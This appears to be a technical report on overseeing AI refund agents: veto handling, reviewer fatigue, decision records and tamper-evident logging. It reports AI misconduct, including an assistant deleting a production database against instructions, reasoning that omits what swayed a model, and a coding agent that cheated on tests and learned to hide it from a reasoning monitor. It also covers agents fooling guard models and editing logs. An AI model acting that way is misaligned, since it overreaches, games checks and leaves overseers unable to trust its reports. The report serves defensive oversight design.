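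The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It found no work that tested undoing an agent's outside actions after the agent's authority had lapsed. In the refund system, permission to refund lasts 15 minutes, so it could easily lapse before a refund has to be undone. The retailer's software or staff should therefore handle the cleanup.

Other agents may be waiting for the vetoed action. The coordinator needs to know that the €60 has not gone out, and a refund that was waiting for the last of the day's budget can now proceed. The message has to distinguish a refusal from an unknown outcome. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists 13 ways in which a tool call can end. It says that after a crash, the agent should be told that the outcome is unknown and that it must check before repeating the call.

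### Appeals and overrides

Because so many vetoes are wrong, someone must be able to reverse them. In Codex, a user can pick one of up to ten recent denials and approve it for a single retry. The approval covers only that exact action, not similar ones. This is a sensible model for the retailer. If an employee approves one customer's €240 refund, the next €240 refund should still need its own approval.

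A person's rejection also has a scope, which may be one action or a whole approach. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend letting users specify which they mean. An employee who declines a €240 refund may think that €180 would be fair, or that the customer should get nothing. If the coordinator receives only "rejected", it may try €180 in either case.

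### The arithmetic of wrongful vetoes

Wrongful vetoes take up most of the reviewers' time because harmful actions are rare. Suppose 10 of the retailer's 10,000 daily actions are harmful and the check catches 9 of them. It also stops 1.2% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 120. Only 9 of the 129 vetoes, or 7%, are correct. Reviewing all 129 at three minutes each takes about six and a half hours a day.

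Customers notice the problem more often than the 1.2% suggests. If a request involves ten actions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful veto is

1 − 0.988¹⁰ ≈ 0.11,

so about 11% of requests are affected. Real errors tend to cluster. If each affected request met three wrongful vetoes, as in the *TACT-Bench* example, only 40 of the 1,000 daily requests would be affected, but those customers might not get their refund without a person's help.

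To find out which changes help most, let N be the number of actions, h the number of harmful ones, c the share of harmful actions that the check catches and f the share of harmless actions that it wrongly stops. The share of vetoes that are right is

ch / (ch + f(N − h)).

There are 999 harmless actions for every harmful one, so lowering f has far more effect than raising c. Checking fewer harmless actions helps for the same reason. The table assumes that each request leads to one refund and one reply to the customer, and that only these two actions can do serious harm.

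| Change | Vetoes a day | Share that are right | Review time | Requests with a wrongful veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 129 | 7% | 6.5 hours | 11% |
| Catch all 10 harmful actions | 130 | 8% | 6.5 hours | 11% |
| Halve the wrongful vetoes to 0.6% | 69 | 13% | 3.5 hours | 6% |
| Check only refunds and replies | 33 | 27% | 1.7 hours | 2% |
| Check only refunds and replies, at 0.6% | 21 | 43% | 1 hour | 1% |

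Checking fewer actions helps most, provided the unchecked ones are harmless, which would not be true of the general `search_orders` tool. For Codex, OpenAI similarly advises developers to adjust the sandbox to cover routine actions if too many of them need review, rather than teach the reviewer to approve them.

A slower second look at flagged actions also reduces wrongful vetoes. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, a quick filter wrongly flagged 8.5%, which fell to 0.4% when the model then reasoned about each flagged call. But the share of overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, measured on only 52 examples. At the final rates, the retailer would have about 40 wrongful vetoes a day instead of 120, saving four hours of review, but would miss slightly under one more harmful action a day. That trade is worthwhile if the missed action is a wrong refund of at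 most €200, but perhaps not if it is a leak of customers' addresses.

Agents can also take over part of the review. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of its denials. If the retailer's agents matched that rate, staff would have about 65 vetoes to review, which would take a little over three hours.

### How people handle approvals

All of this assumes that human reviewers judge actions correctly. Recent evidence is discouraging. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the agent's plans. These users may not be careless, because most commands are harmless, and OpenAI's automated reviewer approved even more, 99.1%. A test of reviewers' attention has to include actions that a careful reviewer would stop.

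Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the guard model stopped 89%. People caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers might have been more careful with their own files. Still, the gap is large, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

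People did better when they had only 18 plain-language prompts to review and nothing else to do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Some of the overreach was mild, such as adding $12 travel insurance, so a few approvals may have reflected what people wanted.

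The information shown in an approval prompt greatly affects people's decisions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four prompt designs on 80 people, who made 960 decisions. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. This request looks harmless if the prompt shows only that step.

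| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from the summary could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than a reviewer who sees one unsafe request in a thousand. Even with the summary, participants approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

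For the coffee machine, an employee would probably approve a prompt that read only "refund €180 on this order", but would have a reason to stop if it read "this would bring refunds on this order to €360, after a veto of the full amount".

### Fewer approvals, or more

One reason to require fewer approvals is the time they take. If the retailer's staff approved all 10,000 actions and spent 33 seconds on each, as people did with the best prompts, they would need 92 hours a day. With less time, they would approve almost everything. People also switch prompts off when they get too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Flawed review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect of the command clear.

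Placing checks well can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) chose checkpoints by weighing the time people spend checking against the time they lose when an early mistake spoils later steps. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The study measured how efficiently people corrected ordinary mistakes, not how well they stopped harmful actions. Its results also suggest that too few approvals can be inefficient, since the slower method had only one.

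Yan's experiment provides the best evidence against simply reducing the number of prompts. One group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action. The rules were rarely at fault, since participants chose "ask" for 81% of them. But when the prompts came, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions, while people with more prompts approved only 40%. The study doesn't establish why, but it shows that people don't necessarily answer more carefully when they get fewer prompts.

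Guard models cannot fully replace human review either. Anthropic acknowledges that switching to its automated reviewer is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor. Some laws also require human oversight regardless of error rates.

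Another option is to let people interrupt the agent instead of approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than new users, but also interrupt more often. Interrupting works for a draft or a piece of code, but comes too late for a refund, which takes effect before anyone has read about it.

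For the retailer, the evidence favours fixed limits on every refund, human approval for the roughly 40 refunds a day above €200, and a queue for vetoes that the agents can't resolve. Staff should not be able to turn repeated approvals into a standing permission. Salerno and colleagues point out that people who keep approving may just be tired.

The retailer also has to check the reviewers. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change proposals and how quickly they respond, and looking for any whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. Planted test cases measure attention more directly. If the retailer added two refund requests a day that staff should reject, it would have 60 results after a month. If staff caught 48 of them, their true catch rate would probably be roughly 70% to 90%.

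## Writing a record that explains each decision

Each day, the retailer's staff decide on about 40 refunds above €200. If an auditor asks months later why one of them went out, the retailer has to answer from what the software stored at the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that ordinary performance logs show how long a request took and how much text it used, but not which policy document the system retrieved, which instructions were in force or whether a person reviewed the result. A sample of requests is enough to measure performance, but decision records have to be complete because nobody knows in advance which refund an auditor will ask about.

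In July 2025, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, tried to reconstruct the decision from public reports. The reports established the deletion and who was operating the assistant, but not which policy applied or what authorisation covered the action. Replit's internal logs may contain more.

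### From an auditor's questions to the fields

| Auditor's question | Fields |
|---|---|
| What did the agent propose? | Time, agent, tool and every argument |
| What facts did the check use? | The values, their source and when the software read them |
| Which rules applied? | Policy version and the result of each rule |
| What was the verdict, and who or what reached it? | Allow, veto or escalate; the rule, the guard model and its version, or the employee |
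| Why? | The reason stated by whoever decided |
| On whose authority did the agent act? | Delegation chain |
| What happened next? | Outcome, with the payment service's reference |
| What came before and after? | Identifiers of the messages, lookups and attempts connected with the action |

Logs often record an action without its arguments. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows an agent calling a database but omits the query. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) found a similar gap in a draft internet standard for agent identity. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. In the refund system, a log without arguments would record a €6 refund and a €260 refund identically.

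The record should contain the facts themselves, because a reference to the order database is of little use once the order has changed. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes a "decision artifact" that stores the goal, the policy versions, the circumstances at the time and the options that the policy ruled out. In a test on policies for cloud software, every decision could be reproduced from its artifact alone. The artifact also had enough information to answer all six of Chernov's audit questions, while a conventional log had enough for only two. Chernov chose the questions, so the score is weak evidence about other systems, but the retailer could still use the method by applying the stored policy version to the stored facts each night. Any different verdict would point to a missing field or a bug.

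This test is less useful for a guard model, which may give a different answer the second time. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) recommends rejecting any record that lacks the model version, the prompt version, a named reviewer or a rationale for each intervention.

The record needs separate fields for the policy's verdict and for whether the call went ahead. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a system that can run in an observation mode, in which it records that the policy would deny a call but lets the call proceed. A retailer might use the same approach to try out a new fraud rule for refunds. If the record contained only "deny", an auditor would wrongly conclude that the refund had not gone out.

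An "allow" doesn't prove that the action happened either. Shaw sent the system 155,946 requests while deliberately causing crashes, network failures and other faults. For 287 of them, the system stored a decision but the client never got an answer. Another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client had stopped waiting. The outcome in the record therefore has to come from the payment service.

It also matters which program writes each field. In Zhao's invented example, a company's policy requires a person to approve the exact recipient and attachment before an agent emails a document to an outsider. For one email, the records from the agent, the approval server and the mail gateway match. For another, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its own chat window, and the server has no matching approval. The second email breaches the policy, even though somebody may well have clicked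 "yes". In the refund system, the staff queue should record approvals, including the order and the amount, and the coordinator should be unable to write one.

### A €260 refund from veto to payment

A customer reports that a €260 food mixer arrived with a broken motor housing. A payments agent proposes a full refund, and the checking software vetoes the proposal because the refund exceeds €200. The coordinator passes the proposal to staff. An employee approves it 38 minutes later, the software checks the facts again, and the payment service sends the money.

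Since nobody should edit an entry once it exists, the software adds a new one at each stage and links it to the one before:

```json
[
 {"entry": "D-901", "time": "2026-11-12T14:02:09Z", "event": "veto",
  "inputs": ["complaint M-3310", "order lookup L-77"],
  "agent": "payments-2", "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {"order": "51877", "amount_eur": 260},
  "authority": ["manager H. Lind", "coordinator", "payments-2"],
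  "facts": {"price_paid": 260, "refunded_before": 0,
            "paid_today": 11840, "source": "payments database"},
  "policy": "refunds v14",
  "rules": {"one_refund_per_order": "pass", "not_above_price": "pass",
            "daily_limit": "pass", "above_200_needs_person": "fail"},
  "verdict": "deny", "decided_by": "checking software",
  "reason": "refunds above 200 euros need a person's approval",
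  "outcome": "not run"},

 {"entry": "D-902", "time": "2026-11-12T14:02:16Z", "event": "escalation",
  "follows": "D-901", "agent": "coordinator", "tool": "ask_staff",
  "arguments": {"proposal": "D-901"},
  "authority": ["manager H. Lind", "coordinator"],
  "policy": "refunds v14", "verdict": "allow",
  "decided_by": "checking software", "outcome": "in staff queue"},

 {"entry": "D-903", "time": "2026-11-12T14:40:31Z", "event": "override",
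  "follows": "D-902", "written_by": "staff queue",
  "decided_by": "employee S. Moreau",
  "authority": ["manager H. Lind", "employee S. Moreau"],
  "shown": ["proposal D-901", "reason for veto", "photographs"],
  "approves": {"order": "51877", "amount_eur": 260},
  "reason": "photographs show a broken motor housing"},

 {"entry": "D-904", "time": "2026-11-12T14:40:33Z", "event": "payment",
  "follows": "D-903", "agent": "payments-2", "tool": "issue_refund",
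  "arguments": {"order": "51877", "amount_eur": 260},
  "authority": ["manager H. Lind", "coordinator", "payments-2"],
  "facts": {"price_paid": 260, "refunded_before": 0,
            "paid_today": 14310, "source": "payments database"},
  "policy": "refunds v14",
  "rules": {"one_refund_per_order": "pass", "not_above_price": "pass",
            "daily_limit": "pass", "above_200_needs_person": "pass, see D-903"},
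  "verdict": "allow", "decided_by": "checking software",
  "outcome": "paid", "payment_reference": "P-55102"}
]
```

The record includes the `shown` field because people approve fewer unsafe requests when the prompt gives them more information. If the refund later turns out to be a mistake, the retailer can check whether the employee had the photographs.

A log of successful calls would contain much less. Leaving aside the coordinator's task assignments, it would look like this:

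```text
14:01:55  records     get_order     order 51877             ok
14:02:16  coordinator ask_staff     proposal, order 51877   ok
14:40:33  payments-2  issue_refund  order 51877, 260 euros  ok
```

An auditor can tell from these three lines that a payments agent refunded €260 about 38 minutes after the coordinator contacted staff, but not whether anyone replied. The lines would be the same whether the refund was a properly approved exception or a breach of the rules. The employee might have approved €260, approved a smaller amount or refused, and the agent might have tried again while the check was down. The auditor also can't tell whether the mixer cost €260 or whether the limit was still €200 that day.

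### Five conditions and how to measure them

Nian and colleagues call a system auditable if it meets five conditions, each matching one of an auditor's basic questions. The record must show what happened, in what context, whether the action complied with the policy and who was responsible, and the auditor must be able to trust the record.

The first condition is that actions are recoverable. Let S be the steps that matter to the policy and C the steps in S about which the record contains anything at all. The action coverage rate is

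|C| / |S|.

Record fidelity is the share of necessary fields that the record preserves, averaged over the steps in C. Fidelity can differ widely from coverage, because a log may list every call but omit every argument. For the mixer, S contains the vetoed proposal, the escalation, the approval and the payment. The short log includes two of these four steps, so its coverage is 50%. If the necessary fields are the time, agent, tool, arguments and success or failure, its fidelity is 100%.

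The next condition is that the record covers the whole run, including phases such as retries, approvals and hand-offs. Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of phases an auditor can identify from the record. Gap burden is the total size of the missing phases, measured in steps or time, because a missing phase may contain one step or a thousand. The mixer refund has five phases: lookup, veto, escalation, approval and payment. The short log shows three of them, so its coverage is three fifths and its gap burden is two steps.

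A policy is checkable if the record contains enough to determine whether the system complied. The policy decidability rate is the share of rules that can be checked this way. Audit detection latency is the time between a violation and when the record shows it. Version 14 of the refund policy has four rules. The short log, together with the day's other entries, is enough to check the limit of one refund per order and the daily budget, but not the approval rule or the rule against refunding more than the customer paid.

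Nian and colleagues measure responsibility by attribution completeness, the share of steps in S for which the record contains the whole chain from the agent that acted back to the person who authorised it. They also measure the average length of the chain that an auditor can recover. The short log lists one agent for each of the two steps it covers, so an auditor can't use it to trace either step back to the manager.

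| Measure | Log of successful calls | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | 50% | 100% |
| Record fidelity | 100% | 100% |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | 60% | 100% |
| Gap burden | 2 steps | 0 steps |
| Policy decidability rate | 50% | 100% |
| Attribution completeness | 0% | 100% |
| Average chain length recovered | 0.5 | 2.5 |

These figures assume that the retailer keeps lookup L-77 as a separate entry. The remaining condition, integrity, depends on protections such as hash chains and signatures, which reveal later changes to the record.

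Nian and colleagues let each operator set the minimum scores and give no guidance on choosing them. High average coverage can be misleading. In the earlier calculation, the retailer's checks vetoed 129 of 10,000 actions a day, so a log that omitted every veto would still cover 98.7% of proposed actions. The retailer should therefore calculate coverage separately for vetoes, escalations and overrides.

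### Why one missing field can defeat a whole class of rules

Suppose F is the set of fields that a rule requires, and R is the set of fields that the record preserves across all the steps relevant to that rule. An auditor can decide the rule only if

F ⊆ R.

Nian and colleagues prove that if even one field in F is missing from R, the rule is undecidable. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but comparing two cases, as Zhao does for a related result, shows why. Suppose the employee approved the mixer refund in one case and nobody approved it in the other. If the record has no field for the approver, both cases produce identical entries. Any method that reads only those entries must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

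The retailer writes about 300,000 log entries a month, but without the approver's identity, an auditor can't confirm that any of the roughly 1,200 refunds above €200 had a valid approval. The auditor also can't check rules such as "no employee may approve a refund to themselves" and "trainees may not approve refunds". Adding the time, the model version and the full conversation wouldn't make it possible to check any of these rules.

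Another system may hold the missing field, for instance if the staff queue keeps its own log, but nobody can reconstruct a field that no system stored. Before launch, the retailer should therefore list the fields each rule in its policy requires and compare the list with a sample record.

An empty field is also ambiguous. A blank `approved_by` could mean that nobody approved the refund, that the rule didn't require approval or that the software lost the answer. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their phase measure can't by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Some systems mark the difference. When the system Shaw tested can't read its counters and the settings allow it to continue, it labels the affected rules "not evaluated" instead of recording a pass. *Agent libOS* lists the evidence a complete record would need and identifies what is missing.

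Zhao applies the same caution to claims about many actions. "A person approves every large refund" is too vague to check, so the retailer would need to write something like "an employee approved every refund above €200 in November before payment, under version 14 of the policy". It would also have to name in advance the records that will be used to check the claim, the programs that write them and the rule for reaching a verdict. If the approval log is complete, one unapproved refund contradicts the claim. If part of the log was lost when the retailer changed databases, the verdict on the affected refunds is "undecidable", and the auditor reports the loss separately.

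This applies to rules that software can check from data fields. Nian and colleagues exclude rules such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer" because they depend on what a text means.

### Does the model's own reasoning belong in the record?

The record of the mixer refund contains reasons from the checking software and the employee, but none from the payments agent. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the retailer could store that text. It might have helped an auditor reviewing the coffee machine refund. If the coordinator had written "split the refund to stay under the limit", the auditor would have learned far more than from two refunds of €180.

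*Think Before You Act*, an April 2026 paper that shares its title with the JevAct study, describes a design in which agents retrieve the applicable rules before each action and write out whether the action is permissible. The system saves this text in an audit log along with the verdict.

An agent's written reasoning may not reflect what actually led to its action. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both are old models and the questions were not agent tasks, but the same failure in a payments agent would be serious. A customer's threat to post a bad review could sway the agent, even though its written reasoning cited only the returns policy.

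An agent's written reasoning can still reveal misconduct. In 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker monitored a coding agent that had learned to cheat on its tests in two ways. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. But when the researchers trained the agent to avoid detection by the reasoning monitor, it learned to cheat without mentioning the cheating in its reasoning. A retailer that buys access to a model usually doesn't know whether the developer trained it in a similar way.

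An auditor can therefore give some weight to reasoning that admits a problem, but very little to reasoning that sounds innocent. If the retailer stores the agent's reasoning, it should go in its own field, labelled as the agent's statement, and no rule should treat it as fact. If the agent writes "the customer returned the mixer within 30 days", the software can check the date in the database, but this doesn't show whether the date was the agent's real reason.

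The retailer may not have access to the model's reasoning anyway. Solozobov examined sample records in six formats that agent developers use, and none showed the model's reasoning in a form that an outsider could inspect.

Rerunning a decision can give better evidence of what caused it. *Agent libOS* cites a system called AttriGuard, which replays a run under altered conditions to estimate whether a tool call resulted from the user's request or from untrusted material the agent had read. The retailer could similarly remove the threat from the customer's message and rerun the payments agent several times, since its output varies. If the agent stopped proposing the refund, the threat had probably mattered. This requires the original inputs and model version, which are more useful to store than the agent's explanation. The links between entries don't establish causes either. *Agent libOS* describes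 its own links as structural, meaning they show which record led to which but not why the model made its choice.

Guard models and people can also give reasons that are not the real ones. Zhao notes that neither a logged click nor a formal approval shows what the person understood. The record should still include the reasons that guard models and people give, because their decisions take effect and an auditor can check a reason such as "photographs show a broken motor housing."

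Free text often contains personal details, which is another reason to keep it short. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) allows software to redact a field as it writes the record, but not to alter the record afterwards. This way, the retailer could remove a customer's remarks about their health and keep the order number, the amount and the rule.

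### Whether existing formats can express a veto

Solozobov's comparison covers seven properties of a decision. The table shows how many of the six sample records fully contained each one.

| Property | Samples with full information | Where it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 6 | None |
| Inputs | 5 | Partial in the Model Context Protocol |
| Operator's identity | 5 | Missing in the Model Context Protocol |
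| Authorisation | 5 | Missing in OpenTelemetry |
| Policy applied | 3 | Missing in Claude tool use, OpenTelemetry and the Model Context Protocol |
| State after the action | 3 | Missing in LangSmith and OpenTelemetry; partial in the Model Context Protocol |
| Model's reasoning | 0 | Not open to inspection in any sample |

Each format had only one handmade sample, and one person classified them all, so the results don't show what each format could hold if a developer used it fully. But they suggest that developers who copy the standard examples will record actions much more reliably than the policies behind those actions.

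OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for tracing what software does. It divides a run into spans, each describing one piece of work with a set of attributes. The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines eight operations, including calling a model, invoking an agent and executing a tool, but none for a policy check, a veto or an approval.

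A developer could record the €260 veto as a tool call that ended in an error, but it might then look like a technical fault. The conventions permit custom operation names, so the retailer could define a `policy_check` span, but other companies' software wouldn't recognise it. The messages and system instructions that would help explain the decision are recorded only if developers switch them on. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, a newsletter article, adds that the conventions have no attribute for a person's approval and no way to tie an approval to the action it authorised. The conventions were still in development in April, and OpenTelemetry has since moved them to a separate repository.

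Extensions can fill part of the gap. For example, a Microsoft package adds a guardrail span that can store a denial with a reason such as "Blocked by policy". Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* includes fields for the policy's name, version and decision. The risk category and severity are mandatory, but these policy fields are optional, so a developer can record a veto without the policy version that an auditor would need.

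W3C PROV is a 2013 World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing where data came from. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) explains PROV's three core classes: entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible). In the mixer example, the proposal, the order data and version 14 of the policy would be entities. The check would be an activity that used all three and generated another entity, the verdict. The checking software would be the agent. PROV also has a relation for acting on someone else's behalf, which could record the delegation chain.

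PROV can therefore represent the check behind a veto, but it has no standard term for the veto itself. It describes things that happened, and a blocked payment didn't happen. The retailer would have to define an entity type called "denial" and agree on its meaning with anyone who reads the records.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) compares PROV with the relations needed to trace an agent's work. PROV covers using, generating and deriving data. It has only weaker versions of four other relations, including one event triggering another and one invalidating another. It can't directly express that a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim, because that depends on the content. One example is the link between the photographs and the employee's reason for approving the refund.

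The retailer can combine formats. It can keep its own decision record as the main source and put the entry number, such as D-901, in the matching OpenTelemetry span, so that an engineer investigating a failed call can find the veto. If an outside auditor needs the history in a standard form, software can convert the linked entries to PROV, as long as the original record contains the necessary fields.

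## Protecting the records from alteration and loss

If the retailer keeps its decision records in an ordinary database, anyone with an administrator's password can change them. Suppose an employee approved the €260 refund for the food mixer as a favour to a friend. Someone with that password could change the recorded amount to €160, making it look like a refund that needed no approval.

Nian and colleagues rank protection against such changes on four levels:

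| Level | Protection | Who can still change the record unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone who can edit the log |
| 1 | Append-only: the software refuses to delete or reorder entries | Anyone who can get around that software |
| 2 | Hash chain: each entry depends on the one before | Anyone who can recalculate the whole chain |
| 3 | Signatures on entries or batches | Anyone who holds the signing key |

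### How a hash chain works

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the previous hash. If rᵢ is the content of entry i, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two texts together, then

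hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ).

The first entry uses a fixed starting value as h₀.

SHA-256 is too laborious to work out by hand, so take a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the refund amount and keeps the last three digits. With a starting value of 1, three refunds give these hashes:

| Entry | Amount | Stored hash | Hash after changing €260 to €160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €60 | 097 | 097 |
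| 2 | €260 | 849 | 749 |
| 3 | €45 | 458 | 758 |

If the employee changes only the amount, an auditor who recalculates the chain will get 749 for entry 2 instead of the logged 849 and know that something is wrong. If the employee also replaces 849 with 749, the mismatch moves to entry 3. To hide the edit, the employee has to recalculate every later hash, which takes a computer very little time. The last hash then changes from 458 to 758. The recalculated chain is valid, so an auditor will notice the edit only if they wrote down 458 beforehand.

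Signatures make it harder to alter records without being detected. The logging software signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An employee who can edit the log but doesn't have the private key can't produce valid signatures for altered entries.

### Proving that one entry is in the log

To check one entry against the last hash of a chain, an auditor needs all the entries that follow it. The retailer's 10,000 actions a day add up to 3.65 million entries a year, so checking a randomly chosen entry would involve about 1.8 million others on average. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, solved this problem with a form of Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d,

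root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d)).

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the retailer supplies the entry with d and H(a ‖ b). The auditor calculates c from the entry, combines it with the two hashes and compares the result with the known root. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A year's log has 3,650,000 entries, and log₂ 3,650,000 ≈ 21.8, so the proof needs about 22 hashes, or 704 bytes with SHA-256. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach needed about 3 KB for a proof that would have taken 800 MB with a hash chain.

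The tree also allows a short proof that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order. Without this proof, the retailer could roll the log back to last week, write a different history from there and publish a new root. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website security certificates, relies on both kinds of proof, and *Right to History* (2026) applies the same approach to agents' actions.

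These proofs work only if someone requests them. Crosby and Wallach point out that if a log's keeper knows nobody will ever check a particular root, it can alter the entries under that root without being caught.

### What a valid log does not prove

A log can pass all these checks and still lack events that never reached it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, state that their system does not guarantee a complete log. Entries can go missing even when nobody is attacking the log. In tests reported in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), 9.66% of records disappeared without an error message when two programs wrote to the same log at once, and 31.32% when eight did. The retailer's agents should therefore send their entries to a single program that writes them one after another, as the Flight Recorder does.

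An entry may also have been false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of the coding agent aider, then made the software that runs the agent write false records. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

A hash chain also does not reveal that someone has cut off its end. If the employee deletes the last 50 entries, the remaining ones still form a valid chain. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, the chain revealed the change at every position except the last entry. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, therefore recommends storing the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere else.

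Finally, whoever controls both the log and the signing key can rewrite the log and sign it again. They can also keep two histories, each valid by itself, and show them to different people. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested such a split at ten positions and could not detect any of them from the log alone, but detected all ten by comparing the log with roots published earlier.

### Publishing the latest hash

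Most of these remedies involve giving the latest hash to someone who can't be made to change it. The retailer could email the hash and the number of entries to its outside auditor every hour. Rewriting or shortening the log would then produce a mismatch with the emailed values, unless the change affected only entries added since the last email. A timestamping service can serve the same purpose by signing the hash together with the time. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against signed mandates, has such a service timestamp its Merkle roots at intervals.

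The Flight Recorder publishes its roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. From measured usage and assumed fees, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one root for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum. The retailer would pay about $84 a year, and each batch of 100 events would take about 14 minutes to fill. Publishing directly on Ethereum would cost about $250,000 a year.

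A blockchain is most useful when the parties to a dispute have no third party they both trust. If the retailer and the courier disputed who had agreed to pay for a broken kettle, neither would have to rely on the other's log server. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already chosen an auditor. Publishing a hash proves only that a record existed and hasn't changed since. If the retailer loses the record, nobody can reconstruct it from the hash.

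### Letting someone else write a record

A published hash can't expose an entry that was false when the software wrote it, so an auditor also needs an account from a different source. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. They then kept a separate ledger of every process the agent software started and all its traffic with the model. In one set of tests, with rules fixed in advance, comparing the ledger with the software's own record exposed 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones.

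Careful reading was a poor substitute for the ledger. Three language models read the records without it. Two noticed about half of the alterations, and the third noticed 85% but also flagged 42% of the unaltered records. Only 37% of the alterations were noticed by at least two of the three human readers.

The ledger needs protection too, because an operator who controls both accounts can falsify both. Dai and colleagues therefore compared 708 model calls with the model provider's copies, and all matched exactly.

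The service that carries out the action could also act as a witness. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that each service an agent calls sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. Creating a 467-byte receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to send it to a log. An outside payment company could use this method to confirm that it received a request for €260, whatever the retailer's own log contains.

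Receipts would not cover the retailer's own vetoes, because a call that the checking software blocks never reaches the payment company. A dishonest service could also sign a false receipt, and a log could return ten receipts when it holds twenty. The main obstacle is adoption. Figuera acknowledges that no services issue these receipts yet and that they have little reason to start.

### Keeping the log out of the agents' reach

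An agent that can edit its own log can erase the record of its mistakes, either by accident or because of a planted instruction. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the permission rules, the keys and the log on a separate machine that the agents have no password for. The agents can send it requests but can't read or rewrite what it stores.

The retailer should separate people's access in the same way. The manager responsible for refunds should not administer the log, and whoever administers it should not be the only person holding the published hashes. The retailer also needs separately controlled backups, because a hash can reveal that an entry is missing but can't restore it.

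If an attacker takes over the logging machine, no hash or signature can guarantee that later entries are true. Hashes published before the break-in still protect earlier entries, so publishing hashes more often leaves fewer entries exposed.

### Systems for AI and what they cost

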